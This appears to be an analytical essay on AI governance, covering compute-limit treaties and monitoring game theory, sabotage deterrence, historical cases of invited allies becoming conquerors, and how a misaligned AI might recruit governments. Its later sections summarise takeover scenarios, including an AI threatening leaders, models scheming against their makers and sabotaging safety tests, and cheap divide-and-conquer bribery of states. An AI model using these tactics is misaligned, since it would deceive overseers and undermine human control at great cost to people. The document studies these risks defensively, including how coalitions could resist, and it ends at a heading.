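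The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach that limit. But if better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about seven months.

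This is why the draft also restricts research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could enforce those restrictions, but deliberately leaves open which research to forbid. Deciding that may be harder than counting chips. Inspectors could interview researchers and protect those who report violations, but a few people working on a new method could go unnoticed for a long time. A ban broad enough to cover their work would also prohibit much harmless science.

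### An agreement that gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much monitoring a pause between two countries would need. In the main example, one country trails the other by six months. If the trailing country secretly resumed development, it would take 12 months to catch up, because it progresses mostly by copying the leader and would have less and less left to copy. The leader would have those 12 months to discover the cheating and restart its own program.

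Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without an answer gets 3.2, and the one left waiting gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Now let *d* be the chance that monitors detect a breakout in time, which sends both countries back to the race. Breaking out is then worth

3.2(1 − *d*) + 1.0*d*

Once *d* reaches about 32%, cheating is no better than complying, which yields 2.5. Deterrence can therefore work with imperfect monitoring, although at that level a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two-thirds of the time.

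In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause. A secret program that starts later has more of it and catches up faster. Monitors then have less time to find it, and keeping the chance of detection at 32% costs more:

| Months into the pause | Months to catch up | Cost of monitoring to each country | Value of pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
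| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

After about 19 months, pausing is worth less than racing, which is worth 1.0, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling that cost prevents an agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart, the limit falls to about 11 months. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research raises the limit to more than 25 months, because a safer pause is worth more to each of them.

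Closely matched rivals have less time. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement is then possible at the original monitoring cost, though one could start if monitoring cost half as much.

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so these dates are weak evidence of how long a real treaty would last. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is decisive in itself, though in the same simulation the leader would restart after a three-year pause and still be first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Gan leaves out false alarms, which could end a pause that both sides were keeping. But the basic problem doesn't depend on the exact numbers, and it is a reason to limit both the use and the growth of computing power during a pause.

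The threat to restart must also be believable. When Gan puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 80%, the leader would rather wait than restart, so the follower has no reason to fear the threat. The threat works only after about six months of safety research have made a race survivable enough. If the two countries need a pause because racing is very likely to end in catastrophe, threatening to resume the race is a poor way to enforce it.

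### Deterrence by sabotage

A state could instead threaten to disable its rival's project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect such threats to produce a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A state sees that its rival is trying to build superintelligence.
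2. If the rival loses control of it, the state's survival is at risk.
3. If the rival keeps control, it could dominate the state, so the state's survival is at risk then too.
4. The state therefore prefers to disable the project before it succeeds, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centers as a last resort.
5. The rival expects this and doesn't try.

This doesn't require the two states to trust each other or to agree about whether AI is likely to escape control. A government that thinks its rival's engineers are excellent has as much reason to attack as one that thinks they are careless.

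*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several precedents for sabotage, including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Germany and Iran could not threaten nuclear retaliation when they were attacked, whereas China or the United States could. The precedents show that states will sabotage dangerous projects, but they are weaker evidence that sabotage can stop a project permanently or that a nuclear power would tolerate it.

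The standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and disable it. Suppose a state values its present position at 0 and a successful breakout at 50, and would lose 30 if its rival sabotaged the project. It holds back only if it thinks sabotage is more than 62.5% likely to succeed. If it moves its data centers underground and cuts that chance to 40%, attempting a breakout has an expected value of 18. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that as projects become harder to sabotage covertly, deterrence could depend on missile threats alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

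The trigger is also unclear. Everyone would recognize a nuclear strike, but AI improves gradually, and a state might not know which model was the last one it could safely allow. The threat fails if the state waits too long, but acting too early starts a conflict over an ordinary product. A data center might also fail by accident, or because of the AI running in it, and its owner might blame the rival.

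Sabotage also doesn't fix whatever made the AI dangerous. It destroys equipment and delays the project, but stolen copies and published methods survive. A state might also sabotage its rival and keep racing. Still, deterrence and treaties can support each other, because both depend on knowing where the large projects are. Inspections would make a mistaken attack less likely, and the threat of sabotage would give states a way to punish treaty violations without resuming the race.

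### How many countries would have to join?

The best reason to think an agreement could work is that there are few leading developers. *The Closing Window* (2026) identifies the United States and China as the two dominant powers in AI and proposes that they start by telling each other where their major data centers are and what their newest systems can do. The channel the two countries agreed on in September could carry this information.

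The chip supply is concentrated too. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips themselves. Japan and South Korea supply other essential equipment and memory. An agreement that restricted chips would therefore need at least six governments: the United States, China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. That is a small group by Barrett's standards, though Beijing would find it difficult to accept Taiwan taking part as a separate government.

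Governments may also be moving toward a common definition of the AI systems that need attention. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, points to South Korean and Chinese frameworks that single out models trained with about 10²⁶ operations. It suggests a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ as an international reference point. Agreeing on which models to test is much easier than agreeing not to build them, and MIRI's proposed ban would start lower, at 10²⁴ operations.

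The compute threshold largely determines who else must join. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of top speed, and few countries outside the leading group could assemble that many unnoticed. Performing 10²⁴ takes about 300, which companies and universities in dozens of countries could obtain. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says every state able to host frontier development would probably have to join. That might mean six governments and perhaps a dozen others at first, but the list would grow as better algorithms and cheaper chips let more countries build dangerous systems.

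Uncertainty about the danger makes the threshold hard to set. If it is too high, a permitted system might cause the catastrophe, but if it is too low, members must give up more and the agreement needs more of them, including some that doubt there is a danger. Governments could leave room to lower the threshold later, as the Montreal Protocol's members repeatedly tightened their limits, but ozone chemistry gave them years to do so. AI capabilities improve within months, and open-weight models follow not far behind, so an agreement that needed a new round of ratifications for every change would soon be out of date.

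## When has an ally invited against a local rival become the conqueror?

For an agreement among rivals to last, each must resist the temptation to bring in someone stronger. Rulers have often asked a foreign power for help against a local enemy, and some of them or their heirs ended up under its rule. Niccolò Machiavelli, a former Florentine diplomat, explained how this happens in the third chapter of *The Prince*, written in 1513.

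Machiavelli thought a strong foreigner would always find someone to let him in, because every country contains people who fear their ruler or want more than they have. Once he is inside, the weaker states rally to him out of hatred for whoever has dominated them. He then has to protect them without letting them grow powerful, and with their help he can weaken the stronger states. In Machiavelli's ancient example, the Aetolians, a league of Greek communities, brought Rome into Greece against Macedon.

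Machiavelli's example from his own time is Venice. In 1499 the Venetians helped Louis XII of France take Milan in return for a share of its territory. Machiavelli wrote that they made Louis master of two-thirds of Italy to gain two towns. Ten years later a French army crushed the Venetian army at Agnadello.

But Louis lost Milan in 1512, and Venice had recovered most of its mainland territory by 1517. Machiavelli blamed Louis's own mistakes, such as strengthening the pope and sharing Naples with Spain. In the fourth chapter of *The Prince*, he gave a more general reason why conquests fail. He argued that a kingdom divided among independent barons is easy to enter, because some baron will always help the invader, but hard to keep, because the remaining barons lead new revolts. He thought the opposite was true of a centralized state like the Ottoman Empire.

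### Ireland

In 1166 Tigernán Ua Ruairc, an ally of the Irish high king Ruaidrí Ua Conchobair, drove Diarmait Mac Murchada out of his kingdom of Leinster. Diarmait found Henry II of England in Aquitaine, swore allegiance to him, and received a letter allowing Henry's subjects to help. He recruited Anglo-Norman lords from Wales, several of whom had poor prospects at home. He promised Robert Fitz Stephen and Maurice Fitz Gerald the town of Wexford. He offered Richard de Clare, known as Strongbow, his daughter Aífe in marriage and, according to the chronicler Gerald of Wales, the succession to Leinster. Gerald was related to many of the invaders, so he was well informed but not neutral.

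*DIB entry of the day* (Mac Shamhráin, 2019), a biography from the Dictionary of Irish Biography, describes two good chances Ruaidrí had to stop Diarmait. The first came in 1167, when Diarmait returned with a handful of foreign soldiers. Ruaidrí fought a skirmish, then let him resume a regional kingship in return for hostages. The second came after Fitz Stephen landed in 1169 with about 390 men. Ruaidrí pursued Diarmait into the forests of Leinster but again made terms instead of fighting. He recognized Diarmait as king of Leinster on condition that Diarmait send the Anglo-Normans home once he had subdued the province. Diarmait handed over his young son as a hostage and then sent for more troops.

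Strongbow landed on August 23, 1170, with about 200 knights and 1,000 other soldiers. He took Waterford, married Aífe and marched on Dublin with Diarmait. When Dublin fell, the Anglo-Normans gave it to Strongbow. Beresford takes this as a sign that the Anglo-Normans were loyal to Strongbow and only nominally employed by Diarmait (*DIB entry of the day*, 2019, the same dictionary's biography of Strongbow). Ruaidrí executed the hostages, including Diarmait's son.

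Diarmait died in May 1171, at the height of his power, and Strongbow took over his kingdom. Henry II did not want one of his lords to have a separate realm, so he crossed to Ireland that October. He kept Dublin, Waterford and Wexford and let Strongbow hold the rest of Leinster as his vassal.

In the 1175 Treaty of Windsor, Ruaidrí accepted English control of Leinster and Meath and agreed to pay tribute. In return, Henry would recognize him as high king of the Irish and help him restrain the English adventurers. Neither king could control his own side, and the treaty broke down within a year. In 1177 Henry began granting his followers kingdoms in Munster that they had yet to conquer. The same year, one of Ruaidrí's sons guided an English force into his father's province of Connacht.

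### Byzantium and the Ottomans

When the Byzantine emperor Andronikos III died in 1341, his heir, John V, was nine years old. The late emperor's chief minister, John Kantakouzenos, expected to govern for the boy, but the empress and her allies turned on him while he was away from Constantinople. He had himself proclaimed emperor and looked for soldiers abroad. Serbia helped him at first and then changed sides. He turned to Umur, the Turkish ruler of Aydın on the Aegean coast, and later to the Ottoman leader Orhan, who married Kantakouzenos's daughter Theodora in 1346. The empress also sought Turkish troops, so if Kantakouzenos had refused their help, he would have had to face them alone.

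He won in 1347. Five years later he was fighting John V, who had grown up and gained Serbian and Bulgarian support. Orhan sent his son Süleyman with about 10,000 men, and they beat John's allies. During this campaign, the Ottomans occupied Tzympe, a small fort on the European side of the Dardanelles. Until then, Turkish troops had usually gone home with their pay and plunder.

Kantakouzenos offered 10,000 gold coins for the fort. While they were negotiating, an earthquake in March 1354 brought down the walls of the nearby port of Gallipoli, and Süleyman moved soldiers and settlers in. Kantakouzenos raised his offer to 40,000. Süleyman answered that God had opened Gallipoli to him, so he had not taken it by force. Orhan pleaded illness to put off a meeting. Kantakouzenos lost his throne later that year and became a monk.

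Much of this story comes from the memoirs that John VI Kantakouzenos wrote to defend himself. Donald Nicol's biography, *The Reluctant Emperor* (1996), is somewhat sympathetic to him, and he had few other places to find an army. Machiavelli used the case to show why borrowed armies are dangerous: "losing, one is undone, and winning, one is their captive". The Ottomans took Constantinople 99 years after they took Gallipoli.

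### China

The Song dynasty made this kind of alliance twice. In 1120 it agreed with the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, to attack the Liao empire, which held land around modern Beijing that the Song wanted back. The Song armies failed to take the region's main city in 1122, so the Jurchen took it and sold it to the Song. The Jurchen also learned from this failure how weak their ally was. They captured the last Liao emperor in 1125 and invaded Song territory that winter. In 1127 they carried off the reigning Song emperor and his father, and the dynasty survived only in the south.

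A century later, the Song sent troops and grain to help the Mongols destroy the Jurchen state, which fell in 1234. When the Song tried to reoccupy their old capitals that summer, the Mongols drove them out, and the war that followed ended in 1279 with the Mongol conquest of all China. In both cases, the Song helped remove the state between them and their ally, though they never let the ally station an army on their land. They might have lost even without helping, since both allies were already winning.

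In 1644 the Ming general Wu Sangui opened a gate in the Great Wall to the Manchus, whose dynasty was called the Qing. He commanded the army at Shanhai Pass, at the wall's eastern end, and his job was to keep them out. In April the rebel Li Zicheng took Beijing, and the Ming emperor hanged himself. Li held Wu's father captive and marched against the pass. Wu wrote to the Manchu regent, Dorgon, proposing a joint campaign against Li and offering land and treasure.

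Dorgon wanted Wu's submission instead of an alliance. Li's army was approaching and Wu had no time to bargain, so he submitted. The combined armies beat Li on May 27, and Dorgon entered Beijing nine days later. According to Frederic Wakeman's *The Great Enterprise* (1985), many residents had come out to welcome the Ming heir, whom they expected to see. Dorgon announced that the Qing had avenged the Ming and would now rule.

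Wu benefited from the conquest for almost thirty years. The Qing made him a prince, married his son to a princess, and left him in control of Yunnan, in the far southwest. He hunted down the last Ming claimant and had him killed in 1662. But his son lived in Beijing as a hostage. When the Kangxi Emperor moved to abolish Wu's domain in 1673, Wu rebelled, and the emperor had his son executed. Wu proclaimed himself emperor in 1678 and died of illness a few months later. The Qing had crushed the revolt by 1681 and ruled China until 1912.

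### Bengal

Siraj ud-Daulah became nawab, or ruler, of Bengal in 1756. He soon captured Calcutta from the British East India Company and alienated many of his own generals, nobles and bankers. The Company's commander, Robert Clive, retook Calcutta in January 1757. By June he had made a deal with one of those generals, Mir Jafar. The Company would help Mir Jafar take the throne. In return, Mir Jafar would pay 17.7 million rupees in compensation for the losses at Calcutta and give large gifts to the soldiers and officials involved.

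On June 23, about 3,100 Company troops faced roughly 50,000 men at Plassey. Mir Jafar commanded a large part of the nawab's army and kept his troops out of the battle. Clive won, with 27 of his men killed. Mir Jafar's supporters then killed Siraj, and Mir Jafar became nawab.

The plotters had reason to think they were staging an ordinary palace coup, because Siraj's grandfather had seized the throne in 1740 with the help of the same banking family. The historian P. J. Marshall and others doubt that even the Company had planned to conquer Bengal. But Mir Jafar couldn't pay what he had promised. The Company took the taxes of several districts to cover the debt, and it kept troops in Bengal that he needed but couldn't afford.

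Mir Jafar then approached the Dutch East India Company, whose forces the British defeated in 1759. The next year the British replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave them three districts. When Mir Qasim built up his own army and challenged British merchants' exemption from customs duties, the British went to war with him and restored Mir Jafar, who died in office in February 1765. The Mughal emperor had fought on Mir Qasim's side and lost. That August he granted the British East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, eight years after it had acted as hired help.

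### Why the guest stayed

In each of these cases, the local enemy was an immediate threat and the invited ally looked like a later one. The ally usually came from farther away, too. But the Manchus were just outside the wall, and Wu invited them because Li's army was already marching on him, so urgency seems to have mattered more than distance.

Inviting an ally could make sense even to a ruler who expected the ally to take over. Suppose he values keeping his throne at 100, living as the ally's subordinate at 40, and defeat by his rival at 0. Alone, he has a 10% chance of winning, so fighting on is worth 10. With the ally's help, he has an 80% chance. Even if the ally is certain to dominate him afterwards, inviting it is worth 80% of 40, or 32.

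Much of the harm fell on people who had no say in the invitation. Diarmait, Wu and Mir Jafar all got what they had asked for and kept it for some time, and two of them died in power. But Diarmait's neighbors lost their kingdoms, and Mir Jafar's successors became pensioners.

While helping, the invited ally learned how to manage without the ruler who had invited it. Strongbow's uncle came with the first landing to study the country for him. The Ottomans campaigned in Thrace for years before they settled there, and the Company's agents knew which of Bengal's courtiers would change sides. The ally also had an army in place when the war ended. By then the local enemy, who might have helped to contain the ally, was dead or beaten, and others had begun siding with it.

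A promise to leave is hard to rely on at that stage. This is especially clear in the bargain of 1169, because Diarmait promised that the Anglo-Normans would leave after promising some of them land.

### The guests who went home

These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they can't show how often an invitation leads to conquest. Suppose rulers invited an ally in 100 times and the ally took over 10 times. If histories discuss all 10 takeovers but only 10 of the other 90 cases, half of the invitations they discuss will have ended in conquest, although the real rate was one in ten.

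Later writers may also have fitted events to the moral. In the best-known British example, a ruler called Vortigern hired Saxons in the fifth century to fight raiders from the north, and they turned on him. The earliest account is by Gildas, a churchman who probably wrote several generations later and wanted to denounce the sins of the Britons. The usual date of about 449 comes from Bede, who finished his history in 731. David Dumville and other historians have warned since the 1970s against building a narrative on such sources. The story may have some basis, since Rome often hired foreign soldiers this way and Gildas uses what look like official Roman terms for the Saxons' supplies. Ancient DNA shows that a great many people came to eastern England from across the North Sea, but not whether anyone invited them.

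Plenty of guests did leave:

| Host | Guest | Reason for the invitation | What the guest did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch rebels | England, 1585 | War against Spain | Held two ports as security and returned them in 1616 for money |
| United States | France, 1778 | War of independence from Britain | Withdrew its main army in 1782 |
| Austria | Russia, 1849 | Revolution in Hungary | Sent nearly 200,000 men and withdrew within months |
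| Saudi Arabia | United States, 1990 | Iraq's invasion of Kuwait | Sent over 500,000 troops, most of whom left in 1991 |

In its treaty of alliance with the Americans, France gave up any claim to Britain's possessions on the North American mainland, even though it had ruled Canada until 1763 and might have wanted it back. Its general, the comte de Rochambeau, arrived in 1780 with about 5,500 men and orders to serve under George Washington. France wasn't a selfless ally, and after the joint victory at Yorktown it tried to limit how much western land the Americans would get, but it had little to gain by staying.

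Nobody seems to have systematically counted invited powers and recorded what they did afterwards. Political scientists have compiled large datasets on alliances and interventions, but most begin in the nineteenth century or later and were designed for other questions. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) studies the states that have disappeared since 1816, so it provides little evidence of how many others invited a foreign army and survived.

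Some cases would be hard to classify in a count. Rome withdrew all its troops from Greece in 194 BCE, so a historian writing that year would have called it an ally that left. By 146 BCE it had returned, destroyed Corinth and taken control. William of Orange came to England in 1688 at the invitation of seven leading Englishmen and took the throne, but he did not annex the country to his own, and Parliament gained power.

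Even a reliable count might make invitations look safer than they are, because rulers may avoid inviting the powers they fear most. The record would then contain few examples of what those powers do when invited.

### What separated the two outcomes

Comparing the two groups suggests some conditions, though a dozen hand-picked cases can't show how much each one matters.

The hosts who stayed independent mostly had a working government and army of their own when the war ended. A large army was not enough by itself. Wu may have had as many soldiers as Dorgon, and Mir Jafar had far more than Clive, but Wu's government had collapsed and Mir Jafar was deep in debt to his ally.

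The outcome also depended on who paid for the invited army. France's war in America added heavily to the debts that helped bring down its monarchy, so keeping troops there would have been ruinous. In Bengal, the Company could pay its soldiers from local taxes, and taxes from each new district it took paid for more. Diarmait paid in land, which his allies could benefit from only if they stayed. But a pledge of territory did not always lead to conquest. England held its two Dutch ports for 31 years, and Elizabeth I turned down an offer to rule the whole country because she did not want the expense or a wider war with Spain.

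Fear of a third power could also restrain the invited ally. France still had Britain to worry about, and other European states would have opposed a Russian annexation of Hungary. The Ottomans had less to fear after 1355, when the Serbian ruler Stefan Dušan died and his empire broke up. A third power could also make matters worse, as when Henry II dealt with Strongbow by taking much of what Strongbow had won.

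Finally, hosts who lost their independence often went on fighting among themselves, so one side or another needed the invited ally again. In 1366 the Count of Savoy captured Gallipoli from the Ottomans and gave it back to Byzantium. Ten years later Andronikos IV, who was rebelling against his father John V, promised it to the Ottomans in exchange for soldiers. They helped him take the throne, and he handed Gallipoli over.

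## Would a government or company side with a powerful AI against its rivals?

Most of the rulers who invited in a future conqueror feared a local enemy more than they feared the outsider. A government or company that feared a rival more than a misaligned AI might make a similar choice. It could knowingly ally with an AI that had escaped its makers' control, give its own AI more and more authority because a rival was doing the same, or shield an AI from restrictions that others wanted to impose.

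### Allying with an escaped AI

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman describes how a government might come to ally with an AI. If the United States and its allies led in AI and lost control of one of their systems, that system could contact an outcast government such as North Korea's, or a great power that had fallen behind, such as China or Russia. The AI would offer technology that could help the country catch up, in exchange for workers and for server farms that the AI controlled.

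Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to help an AI build robot armies. Shulman said one might hope that none would, but he thought the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could hand over some technology immediately, so the government could check that it worked. It could say that it had nothing against people and that treating its hosts well would take few of its resources, which might even be true. It could also warn that if this government refused, its enemies would stay ahead or another country would take the deal.

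The AI could also add threats to its offer. Shulman imagines an AI that releases a disease and protects only those who surrender, or one that shows a leader it can have him killed that day. He compares such an AI to the Spanish conquistadors, whose local allies did most of the fighting against the Aztecs and were later subjugated themselves.

Like Karnofsky, Shulman thinks a misaligned AI might do better by hiding its aims while people build what it needs, so an open alliance isn't his main scenario. Open deals would suit an AI that had to act early, for instance because its makers were about to replace it. In 2023 he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover, by any route, at about one in four or one in five.

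### Arming one's own AI

Because they distrust each other, people might build what a hidden AI needs. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes how this could happen between the United States and China.

In September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. The evidence is circumstantial, and OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model. Events then unfold as follows:

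1. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of people.
2. The committee gives Agent-5 more autonomy in order to beat China.
3. China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, partly because its leader now fears misalignment. OpenBrain's leaders ask the US president, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees with them.
4. In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and promises to counter them. The generals set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.
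5. By the end of that year, new industrial zones run by AI are producing a million robots a month.
6. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace treaty that replaces both AIs with a joint successor. The treaty is really a bargain between the AIs, and in 2030 the successor kills nearly everyone.

According to a summary of *AI 2027*, the AI in the story easily persuades people to deploy it more widely because they already wanted to. Nobody in the story decides to help an AI against humanity.

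In the scenario's other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and researchers shut down Agent-4 and build a safer model. The arms race still pushes both governments to trust and arm their AIs. The governments never come to trust each other, and humanity survives because OpenBrain aligns its AI.

A scenario can show how one step might lead to the next, but it isn't evidence that the steps will happen. This scenario also makes the AI very persuasive and puts a single American company far ahead of the others. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind, so OpenBrain would have reason to fear companies at home as well. But companies don't always act on the fear of falling behind, as OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 showed.

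### Shielding an AI

The scenario's slower ending also shows how a government might protect a dangerous AI without meaning to. American diplomats tell China that its newest model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned, and say they can prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse, but agree to run American tests themselves. DeepCent-2 passes, perhaps because it has sabotaged the tests, and then secretly offers to betray China.

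The Chinese leaders' refusal to grant access is reasonable given what they know. Suppose granting access would do a government 20 units of harm through lost secrets, while keeping a misaligned AI would do 100. The government should grant access if it thinks the AI is more than 20% likely to be misaligned. But a rival that only wanted the secrets would give the same warning about a safe AI, so the warning is weak evidence. If an inspection could reveal whether the AI is misaligned and little else, doing only 2 units of harm, a probability of misalignment above 2% would justify it.

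### How to buy a group cheaply

An AI could also try to divide and conquer by making separate offers or threats to members of a group so that they do not act together. In *Bribing Voters* (2004), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó shows how little this can cost. A developer wants to buy a green space from three neighbors at a very low price. All three oppose the sale, but two votes are enough to approve it. She offers each neighbor a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote proves decisive. Each neighbor then does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and she pays only the pennies.

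Now suppose an AI needs help from three of five states to take over. If it succeeds, all five lose 100, including any that refused. It pays 1 to each state that accepts its offer, but promises 101 instead to any state whose acceptance proves decisive. These are one state's payoffs:

| Other states that accept | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 101 − 100 = 1 | 0 |
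| 3 or 4 | 1 − 100 = −99 | −100 |

In every row, each of the five gains 1 more by accepting than by refusing, so all five accept. Any one of them could then have refused without changing the outcome, so the AI doesn't have to pay anyone 101 and imposes a loss of 500 for a total payment of 5.

The promise of 101 matters even though the AI never pays it. Without it, only two states might accept, because a third would gain 1 by accepting and lose 100. The method also fails if the AI needs all five states, because every acceptance would then be decisive and the AI would owe 505.

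*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) shows that an outsider can sometimes succeed without such a promise. In its example, a monopolist has 100 customers, and a new competitor would need 15 of them to operate efficiently. If 86 customers sign a contract not to buy from the competitor, only 14 are left and it will stay out. All the customers would be better off if they all refused to sign, but a customer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too.

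The monopolist can also approach customers one at a time. Suppose it needs signatures from 90 of its 100 customers, each customer would lose 14 without a competitor, and keeping the competitor out is worth 10 per customer, or 1,000 in all. Paying 90 customers 14 each would cost 1,260, which is too much. But the monopolist could pay the first 70 a total of 980. It would then be willing to spend another 280 on the last 20 signatures, because they would secure 300 in profits from the remaining 30 customers. Those 30 know this, so they expect the competitor to stay out whatever they do, and they sign for nothing. An AI could likewise pay its first allies well and then win over the rest for almost nothing.

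However, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) stress in a follow-up that such contracts are normally too expensive to be worthwhile and work only under limited conditions.

Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, studies what happens when one party makes deals with many others and each deal also affects outsiders. He finds that the deals can be bad for the group, for reasons that depend on whether the offers are public. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017), in *Private contracting with externalities*, find that divide-and-conquer offers can work in public but fail in private if a party that receives a surprising offer doesn't change its beliefs about what the others were offered. This could be a problem for an AI in hiding. But Dal Bó's method works even with secret offers, because each state does better by accepting, whatever the others do, and so doesn't need to know what they were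 offered.

### Breaking the offer

Dal Bó (2007) assumes that the voters can't make binding contracts with each other and that they believe the outsider's promises. The outsider must also be able to reward decisive votes differently.

A binding joint commitment can therefore stop states from accepting the AI's offer. Suppose each of the five states leaves a deposit with a third party and forfeits 2 if it accepts. Accepting then leaves a state worse off by 1 whatever the others do, so all five refuse. The AI could pay more, but if the forfeit were 100, it would have to pay each state 101 to make accepting better by 1 again, for a total of 505, which is more than the states stood to lose.

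Repeated dealings can keep states united without a deposit. Suppose the AI makes the same offer every year, and three acceptances cost each state 100 in that year only. The states agree to refuse as long as nobody has ever accepted, and to all accept every year after anyone does. A state that accepts first gains 1 this year and loses 99 in every later year. If it values each year at 90% of the one before, those later losses are equivalent to losing 891 today, so the AI would have to offer it more than 891. But this agreement fails if one success gives the AI permanent control.

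Communication alone may not be enough to keep rivals united. *Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009), an experiment based on the monopolist's problem, found that communication helped buyers resist when the seller had to offer them all the same terms. When buyers could communicate, the seller was more likely to succeed if it could offer them different terms, which it did through divide-and-conquer offers.

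Enlarging a coalition against a powerful AI may not make it harder to bribe. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, find that larger committees are cheaper to buy, while requiring a larger majority or having more diverse members makes them more expensive. The cheapest method is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority, because each member then expects the proposal to pass without their vote.

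### Why threatened groups stay divided

Park and Tegmark (2023) use a mathematical model in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* to explain why people with a common opponent may never unite. The opponent in their model is a movement to replace human workers with automation, but the same mathematics could describe a hostile AI.

The human side is split into *m* parts and its opponent into *n*. They fight a series of battles. The humans win the war once they have won *n* more battles than they have lost, and they lose it once they have lost *m* more than they have won. Let *s* be the opponent's total strength divided by the humans' total strength. Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, so the humans win any one battle with probability 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*). Their chance of winning the war is

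*q* = (1 − (*sm*/*n*)^*m*) / (1 − (*sm*/*n*)^(*m*+*n*))

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) if *sm* equals *n*. Against a united opponent (*n* = 1), the formula gives these results:

| Opponent's relative strength | Humans united | Two parts | Five parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 97% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 43% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 24% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% | 2% |

Division helps slightly against a weak opponent, because one defeat doesn't end the war. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against a strong enough opponent, and they assume for the rest of the paper that the opponent is that strong.

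They also assume that uniting requires everyone's consent and costs each member *c* in advance. Victory is worth *b* to a member in every later period, and *r* measures how heavily the member discounts the future. A member agrees to unite only if

(*b*/*c*) × (increase in *q*) / (*e*^*r* − 1) > 1

Against an opponent twice as strong as the humans, uniting five parts raises the chance of victory from 10% to 33%. A member that values each year at 95% of the one before will agree to unite if a year of victory is worth at least 22% of what it gives up to unite. If it values each year at only 37% of the one before, a year of victory must be worth about 7.4 times what it gives up.

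Members may also refuse to unite because they underestimate the harm of losing or expect to benefit if the opponent wins. Others may think the opponent is so strong, or so weak, that uniting would make no difference.

The model requires unanimous consent, which makes unity harder than it often is in practice. For example, only a fraction of the Greek cities fought Xerxes, and they still defeated him. Park and Tegmark support their predictions with historical examples and with quotations from AI executives that could encourage people to wait and see. They acknowledge that the quotations don't prove any intent to divide people. The examples are also hand-picked, so they can illustrate the model but not test it.

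### What would a leader have to believe?

Few governments would trust an AI that had already betrayed its makers. In the five-state example, suppose a state receives the payment of 1 immediately but doubts the promise of 101. If exactly two others accept, it will join them only if it is more than 99% sure that the AI will pay. The AI could instead promise 1,000, which would require only about 10% confidence and would still cost it nothing if all five accepted. But no payment can compensate a government for its own destruction. Distrust doesn't remove the danger completely, though, because a state that expects at least three others to accept still does better by taking the 1.

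A ruler who shares power with an AI also risks being replaced by it. Suppose a ruler cares only about how long he stays in power, and an AI would protect him for five years and then remove him. If he has a 5% chance of falling each year without its help, he can expect to last about 20 years, so he should refuse. He should accept if the chance is 50% a year, because he can then expect to last only about two. An elected leader with four years left would be out of office before the AI turned on him, though he might still care what happened to his country afterward. A model that promised to put a failing company back in the lead could tempt it in a similar way.

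An alliance with an escaped AI therefore makes sense only to leaders who expect to lose to a rival soon, think the AI would treat them better than the rival would, and believe it would keep its word for as long as it matters to them. Such leaders may exist, but a government that close to defeat may have few chips or power stations to offer the AI.

Today's leaders also want control, as Biden and Xi showed when they agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They are unlikely to submit knowingly to an AI, but they may still arm or shield one that they believe they control. Even a leader who cares about the distant future could do this if he fears a rival and mistakenly believes he controls his AI.

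## How could an AI recruit human helpers?

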